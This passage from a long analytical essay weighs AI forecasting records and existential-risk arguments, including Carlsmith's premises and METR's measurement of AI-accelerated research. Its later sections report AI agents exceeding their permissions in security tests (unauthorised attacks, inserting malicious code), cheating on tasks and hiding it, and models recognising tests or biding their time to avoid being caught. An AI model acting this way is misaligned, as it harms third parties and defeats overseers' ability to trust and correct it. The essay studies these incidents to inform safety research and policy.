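The forecasters' reasons are easier to judge. Many of those who gave low probabilities correctly pointed to Clay's rules. Others argued that language models could not produce deep conceptual breakthroughs or that AI would need an entirely new architecture. One specialist wrote that the current generation of AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative mathematics. Forecasters also noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, but those mathematicians had worked without AI of this kind.

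Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Later reports identified it as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and about two months off on the date, though a rival company solved it first. Mayland said his forecast depended most on how seriously he took Hassabis. Goldman would advise caution about someone with such an obvious interest in impressing the public, but Hassabis also knew things outsiders didn't. Clay's president, who had no such commercial interest, said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

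### Benchmarks that rose faster than expected

Clay's rules can't explain the panel's forecasts for FrontierMath. The three tiers in LEAP's question range from problems for very good undergraduates to ones that need a specialist. The best model had solved 19% of the problems when the organisers wrote the question. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. AI reached 94% in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

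On METR's benchmark of software tasks, an 80% time horizon of two hours means that an AI succeeds on about 80% of tasks that take a human expert two hours. In the spring of 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, LEAP's panellists forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The increase from 1.5 hours was most of what the median expert had predicted for the whole year.

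Panellists also forecast when AI would reach eight hours, and the median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. In March 2025 METR had found that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings, or 17 months at that rate, so AI would reach eight hours in September 2027. Experts therefore expected progress to slow considerably, and superforecasters expected it to slow a little. Both may still be right about the eight-hour date, though the result in May is early evidence against the experts' forecast.

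### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from several groups, including his own, with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers and encourages some of them to work on the risks of AI. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he later joined LEAP's panel. His main comparisons were:

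| Measure | What others expected | What Todd expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median LEAP expert) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Well below Todd's figure | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 6 hours | About 3 hours by the spring |
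| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 | A range that included the result | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Events that leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. The largest error he reports comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of this by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". If that was his answer to LEAP's question,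 it may still score well, because Clay's two-year rule could keep a solution from counting by the deadline.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but it stayed on the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4%. If scores are doubling, forecasters who see a rise from 2% to 4% should expect a later rise from 10% to 20%. Scores can't keep doubling near the top of the scale, but this error matters a great deal when they are low.

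His comparison would be biased even if he had been perfectly fair. By October 2026, AI may already have passed a forecast for December 2026 or 2030, proving it too low, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until its date arrives. A review done before then will therefore find too many underestimates. This probably doesn't explain FrontierMath, where AI passed the experts' 2030 figure about four years early, but it could affect closer cases.

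Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss and judged the informal ones himself. Several of the forecasts concern much the same ability, since a model that gets better at reasoning will usually improve at both mathematics and programming. His verdict on company leaders is the least rigorous, because he doesn't score a fixed list of their statements, and the deadlines for some of their boldest predictions haven't passed yet. For example, in January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted AI that would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

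### Loud predictions that failed

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression. The website collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI and grades them against dated evidence. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 predictions and marked four as missed:

- Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists
- Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
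- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The only prediction that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the site credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had put the chance at more than 16%, which isn't the same as predicting it would happen. Paul Christiano, a researcher who disagreed with him about how suddenly AI would improve, had put it at 8%. The site also made Musk's statement sound firmer than it was, as he had called the outcome "increasingly likely". Treating probabilities as yes-or-no predictions makes them simpler to grade but leaves out most of what the forecaster said.

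Five results are far too few to estimate how often such predictions fail. The site also favors loud predictions, so a chief executive's forecast that AI will improve moderately next year is unlikely to appear there. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check verdicts without seeing each other's answers, which may catch careless grading but can't correct for the choice of predictions. The verdicts also depend on the measure chosen. The site judged Hinton by the number of American radiologists, although he had also predicted how well AI would read images and was more accurate about that.

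A pass-or-fail grade also doesn't measure how late something was. The prediction that AI would write 90% of code would fail whether AI reached that level one year after the deadline or 50. Under Todd's rule of six to 18 months, a one-year delay counts as a small error, which it usually is for someone planning a career or a law.

### The trial that surprised the experts

In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, both AI users and AI experts overestimated what AI tools could do. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they used AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

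The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. They had used the tools for weeks on work they knew extremely well, yet they misjudged the direction of the effect. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't see how long it would have taken the other way.

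The result applies to programmers working on projects they already knew well, where they needed less help than a newcomer would. The projects also had high standards for style, testing and documentation, many of them unwritten, and the programmers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained, and a program can mark the answers, so an AI can do well on them and still waste an expert's time on projects like these.

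METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others didn't submit tasks they didn't want to do without it. The experts who had predicted a large speed-up were wrong about early 2025, but later evidence is closer to their prediction.

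### Why both patterns can hold

Most of Todd's evidence is about the median member of a large group of forecasters, while the Ledger covers a few people who made unusually bold claims. If forecasts range from very slow to very fast and the truth lies between the middle and the fast end, the median forecaster will be too slow and the boldest too fast, even if no one is lying or foolish.

They also look at different events. Three of the Ledger's four misses are about work, and using AI at work takes more than a capable system. Someone has to connect the AI to existing systems, check its output, take responsibility for its mistakes and sometimes get permission from a regulator. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expected self-driving cars to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He attributed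 the difference to physical and regulatory barriers that experts may have underrated.

The distinction between ability and deployment has exceptions. Musk's failed prediction was about ability. Revenue, which at least partly measures deployment, grew faster than superforecasters expected. It even outpaced *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, which projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's figure at about $65 billion. Yet he and most other forecasters were right that there would be no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

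Panellists expected 4% of work to be AI-assisted by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues explain that the survey gave them a starting figure of 2%, which later research revised to 4.1% for November 2024. Panellists underestimated the level because they started from a figure that was too low. If the 5.7% is comparable to the revised figure, they also overestimated growth, since they expected AI's share of work to double and it rose by about 40%.

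### Carrying the record over to superintelligence

Some people see these results as a reason to expect superintelligence sooner than most experts do. The median forecaster has recently made the same kind of mistake many times, and Sarma and colleagues note that experts' dates for advanced AI have also tended to move earlier. People who can foresee revising a forecast in one direction should revise it now. Some of the failed reasoning also applies directly to superintelligence. For example, the claim that language models could never do original mathematics is no longer a reason to doubt it.

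The size of the correction is much harder to estimate, because nobody has evidence that experts are wrong about AGI by the same factor as they were about FrontierMath, a single mathematics benchmark. AI passed the median expert's 2030 forecast for FrontierMath in less than a quarter of the time allowed. LEAP's median expert gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it comes this century. If the remaining 24 years were also cut to a quarter, that date would move to 2032.

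Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Developers can therefore reward a model for correct answers millions of times without paying anyone to mark them. Several LEAP panellists who gave high probabilities for the Millennium problems mentioned this advantage. Programming shares it to some extent, but nobody can check as quickly whether a plan to reform a hospital will work or whether a person will make a good leader. A superintelligence would have to outperform humans in virtually all domains, including those where good feedback is rare.

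Simon's dates for human-level AI were far too early, as were most of those in Armstrong and Sotala's collection that had already passed. The recent errors came from expecting progress to be slower than it was. A forecaster who had concluded from the first 50 years that AI researchers are always too optimistic would have made some of the worst forecasts of 2025, and concluding from the last few years that experts are always too cautious could lead to the opposite mistake. The past errors are a better reason to widen the range of plausible dates at both ends than to move the whole range in one direction, though the recent ones do make the very late dates less believable.

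The lag in deployment is reassuring if a superintelligence could affect the world only after hospitals, armies and companies had adopted it. The same frictions that held back the changes Hinton and Altman predicted would then give people years to notice problems. But AI companies can use a new model for their own research as soon as they have it, and a dangerous system might act before anyone had decided to deploy it widely. The record of slow adoption is little evidence about how soon either of these could happen.

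None of the forecasts scored here concerned whether people could keep control of an AI more capable than themselves, and forecasters' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk. Hassabis's success with Navier–Stokes is a reason to listen to him about what his company's systems will soon be able to do, but nothing has yet tested his judgment about whether a superintelligence would obey anyone.

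## Which parts of the question can be tested on present systems

Researchers can't yet observe whether a superintelligence would obey its makers, but they can study parts of that question on present systems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) helps identify which parts. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the funder Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Such a system might still fall short of superintelligence, since it could be worse than people at many other tasks.

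### Six premises

Carlsmith argued that by 2070:

1. Building such systems will be possible and affordable (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
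5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he could multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He didn't publish new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed his mind about.

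Carlsmith was especially unsure about premise 3. Machine learning finds systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, but it doesn't let developers directly choose what those systems aim for. That makes it hard to build a system that would never seek power. But developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually encounters, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

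The premises call for different kinds of knowledge:

| Premise | Kind of question | Who knows something relevant | What would change the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | Empirical | Machine-learning researchers, chip specialists, forecasters | AI overtaking the best humans at research or strategy, or stalling below them |
| 2. Incentives | Empirical, about markets | Economists, people who build and buy AI | Customers doing just as well with narrow tools as with AI that plans |
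| 3. Difficulty of making it safe | Empirical, but partly about what counts as seeking power | AI safety researchers | A training method that prevents misbehaviour even when the AI sees no sign of supervision |
| 4. Serious damage | Empirical and about institutions | Security engineers, regulators | How companies and governments respond to small incidents |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | Mostly about institutions | Nobody as a whole; security engineers, military planners and political scientists on parts of it | AI agents surviving, or not surviving, determined efforts to shut them down |
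| 6. Existential catastrophe | Conceptual and about values | Philosophers, who can check the reasoning | An argument, since no observation could settle it |

Someone might reject premise 6 because they expect any sufficiently intelligent system to discover what is truly good and pursue it. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason for optimism. If programmers build an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it start trying to win. A philosopher can help people judge whether that reply works, but has no special authority on how bad it would be for humans to lose power.

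The first two premises were forecasts in 2021 and are now close to observations. AI agents have resolved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians could not, and companies compete to sell agents that carry out long plans. People can still dispute whether these systems understand power well enough to meet Carlsmith's third condition.

### How far the total moves

If further evidence made the first two premises certain, Carlsmith's total would rise from 5.1% to 9.9%. Premises 3 and 5 matter much more. No field has authority over premise 5, and safety researchers can study premise 3 only on weaker systems. Leaving his other four figures as they were, the total would be:

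| | Premise 5 at 10% | Premise 5 at 40% | Premise 5 at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 at 10% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Premise 3 at 40% | 1.3% | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| Premise 3 at 90% | 2.9% | 11.6% | 26.0% |

The highest total is 81 times the lowest. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures for all the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

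A group of superforecasters later worked through the same premises. They judged the first three together to be about twice as likely as Carlsmith had, yet put the overall risk at only 1%. They gave 25% for premise 4, 5% for premise 5 and 40% for premise 6. Compared with Carlsmith, they thought people were more likely to build dangerous AI but society was much less likely to fail to contain it. Nate Soares, at the other extreme, put the risk above 77%, partly because he expected society to respond incompetently even if the technical problem proved fairly easy.

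Dividing a question into premises can also distort the answer. Someone reluctant to give any premise more than 80% can't get above 26% with six premises (0.8^6), but could reach 51% with three. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing his argument to three premises, which gave 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or 4.6%. The result is only mildly reassuring because, as he said, he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Some reviewers objected that he had listed what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have listed what must go right to prevent one. Carlsmith accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, and would have added a percentage point or two for this.

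He also had a doubt about himself. The people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, and most of them were in that circle because they were already worried. He tried to allow for this but found it hard.

### Measuring AI's help with AI research

If AI helps companies build better AI, premise 1 could come true sooner and people would have less time to react to the failures in premises 4 and 5. This was mostly theoretical in 2021, but an outside evaluator tried to measure it in 2026.

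METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment. It estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as progress between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

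Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

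METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. An AI could improve twice as fast at those tasks without improving twice as fast at choosing which research to pursue.

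The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation now puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds ever better AI, less than a year away. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but about one year of faster progress on well-specified tasks is weak evidence for such a date.

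### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. The company's public risk report in August 2026 put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

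No available method can measure the difference between 1.97 and 2, so people had to judge whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it.

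On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or only expects one. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. That may be sensible, since a warning issued only after proof can come too late, but it means that a forecast by the company's own staff takes the place of a measurement.

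In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that Anthropic's survey of staff who used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answer such surveys unreliably. In METR's own trial, for example, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

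### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the key evidence to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

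Readers who accept METR's conclusion are deferring in an unusual way, because the evidence is secret and even a machine-learning professor trained to assess it can't do so. A patient who can't read her own mammogram can ask another radiologist to read it. A second opinion on METR's evidence would be valuable, since METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

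Even a careful reader with full technical knowledge can miss an acceleration in progress by relying on public data. Mowshowitz explains that anyone who plots only Anthropic's released models can reasonably argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only after adding the company's unreleased models.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than a second, independent measurement would be, because both relied on Anthropic's data. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it also depended on what Anthropic chose to show. Still, METR had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic and published criticisms of its risk reports, so an outsider has better grounds for believing METR's account than Anthropic's alone.

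Evaluators can test some of these questions on released models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests and finds that the abilities most useful for AI research are rising fast but also becoming harder to measure. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show how much better the next model is, so a question that is testable now can stop being testable as models improve.

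### Misconduct in a security test

Premises 3 and 4 are about AI that pursues a goal by harmful means its makers never intended. Researchers can now study milder cases. On 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine evaluation of hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI knew of no harm to anyone.

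AISI ran the tests under unusual conditions, giving the agents internet access and disabling some safety filters to see everything the models could do. According to Cyber Daily, it had also misconfigured some tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers thought that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend, might not need to be told to avoid manipulating people, so they gave no such instruction. AISI said that it had not anticipated how far the agents would go. Its staff specialise in this kind of testing, and they were predicting the behaviour of models they could run, which is far easier than predicting a superintelligence's.

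In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. Yet when they asked it about such an attack separately, it often said it would be harmful. What an AI says about right and wrong may therefore be a poor guide to what it does.

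Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often included the claim that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or better at recognising tests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, lists as a precondition that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from use. Researchers can now look for signs of this ability, but its presence makes their other results harder to interpret.

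### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable figures for cheating, a less dramatic kind of misconduct. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

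OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between Astra and Gemini is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

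These figures are good evidence against the claims that all current AI cheats constantly or that developers can do nothing about it. They are much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If a model never does something in a given number of independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3 divided by that number. They would need about 3 million clean runs to show that a model takes some catastrophic action less than once in a million times. Weinberg's 8 billion mice are an example of the same kind of problem. Even 3 million clean runs would show this only for that model under the tested conditions.

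### Whether the results carry over

Some researchers see cheating by current models as an early form of the behaviour Carlsmith feared. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that a model that cheats when little is at stake may behave worse when the stakes are higher. Faisal cites research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

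Experiments on present agents also show that cheating can spread to new situations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Some agents saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted. On a new problem, with no record of anyone else's work, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and many copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. So a test of one agent can fail to predict what the same model will do in a group, let alone what a more capable model will do.

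Other evidence suggests that greater ability doesn't by itself make AI behave worse. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of ability. But according to CyberScoop, more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected that training methods were the cause. If they are right, better training could solve the problem. Gray Swan's figures fit this, since Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor in 4.1%. CyberScoop adds that the problem could get worse even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because a more capable agent can do more damage each time it cheats.

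The trend also depends on the test. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) described tests in which another AI simulated the whole environment, so nobody could be harmed. GPT-6 Astra attempted forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Its close successor then came first in Gray Swan's ranking. Either OpenAI improved its training within a few weeks, or avoiding one kind of misconduct is weak evidence that a model will avoid another.

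People disagree about what the incidents of 2026 were. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that "rogue" treats software like a person and hides the important issues. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between computer security and AI safety specialists. They say most of the safety community sees an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Someone who sees a security failure will instead ask why agents under test could reach the internet at all. Better isolation would help whatever an agent's goals are, but it becomes less reliable if the agent is better at finding weaknesses than the people who built the barriers.

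The hardest step is from AI that people can supervise to AI far more capable than its supervisors. Carlsmith pointed out that a system with harmful long-term goals might behave well for years, because misbehaving too early would get it caught. If so, good test results become less informative as AI improves. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time, and a dangerous model that can't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. Someone who thought a model equally likely to be safe or dangerous should put the chance that it is safe at 83% after it passes. If a dangerous model can usually recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, that chance is only 51%.

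Failures are still informative. In the second case, a dangerous model fails five times as often as a safe one, so a single failure would raise the probability that the model is dangerous to 83%. But if the testers set impossible tasks, as AISI did by mistake, safe models may fail more often too, and each failure would be weaker evidence of danger.

Researchers can partly imitate the gap between people and a superintelligence by having a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. In 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, though not as well as when it learned from correct answers. The researchers could measure this because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a superintelligence would often lack.

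## Whether expert estimates should guide policy

Experiments on current AI systems leave the chance of catastrophe very uncertain, but governments still have to decide what AI companies may build. Many people who work on AI safety want experts' probabilities to inform those decisions. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argued against this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction from AI.

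### Three ways to justify a probability

In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or personal judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. They have to choose who counts as similar, but the choice might change the answer by only about 20%. Political events are harder to forecast. No country had left the euro by 2015, so anyone forecasting whether Greece would leave had to use other comparisons, such as failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. People estimating the risk of extinction from AI have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

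A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rate of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Researchers have no such theory for AI. Some have estimated when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier, and it doesn't help predict whether people could keep control of AGI.

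That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. The participants' written explanations contained much the same speculation that Narayanan and Kapoor hear from everyone else, such as the idea that an AI might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

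Nobody can defend an estimate of 3% over one of 0.3%. But an estimate can combine the three grounds. Carlsmith's uses some premises that are now close to observations and others that are still guesses, and a reader can see which is which. His estimate is only as solid as its weakest premise, but it is easier to criticize usefully than a bare number.

### Why exaggerated small risks are hard to catch

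Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough to justify a probability the forecaster can't explain, because someone with an excellent record can still habitually exaggerate tiny risks. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and doesn't happen. A forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.01², or 0.0001, while one who gave the true probability gets practically zero. The first forecaster overstated the risk ten-thousandfold, but the penalty is tiny compared with the 0.09 that anyone gets for saying 70% about something that then happens.

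In one thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, answer separate sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Both know every true probability, but G never gives a forecast below 1%. They would have to answer on the order of a trillion questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, they would need about a hundred million.

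These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, and luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would affect the comparison, so a tester could ask only about rare events. If the true probabilities were near one in a million, 300 questions would be enough, because if G's 1% were right, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 independent events happened.

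Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that nobody could detect such exaggeration. But they are right that a forecaster who does well on rare floods and plane crashes may still be wrong about AI, because the events are so different.

They also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. Someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does best to lean towards the top of their range. Leaning high can still be right. A person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%, the average of the two, which is also the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

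One of the essay's readers raised a problem that even perfect forecasters would face. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity is lower if people would try to deflect it, so a government that cancelled its deflection programme because the risk was low would raise the risk. Forecasts about AI also include guesses about how people will respond. Forecasters may estimate a low risk because they expect precautions that a government is thinking of dropping.

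### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call catastrophic misalignment (disaster from an AI that pursues the wrong goals) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about evidence here than in their 2024 essay, where they doubted that forecasters would learn much that could change their minds.

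They still don't expect experts to agree, so they want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove false. Most of their proposals are meant to build resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it. These proposals include early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, calls an intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, puts the burden on companies that didn't cause the harm directly, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The paper also describes how the American government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released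 some. The government later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

People with very different views of AI can support some of these policies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that a technology's effects may arrive gradually at first and still be unprecedented. It nevertheless accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, largely because AI isn't normal. LawAI, a legal research organisation, recommends that governments keep their options open so they can respond to a broad range of scenarios.

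Resilience works best against harms that society can survive and learn from. It helps a hospital recover from a cyberattack, but it wouldn't help much after a permanent loss of control.

### The estimate hidden in a policy

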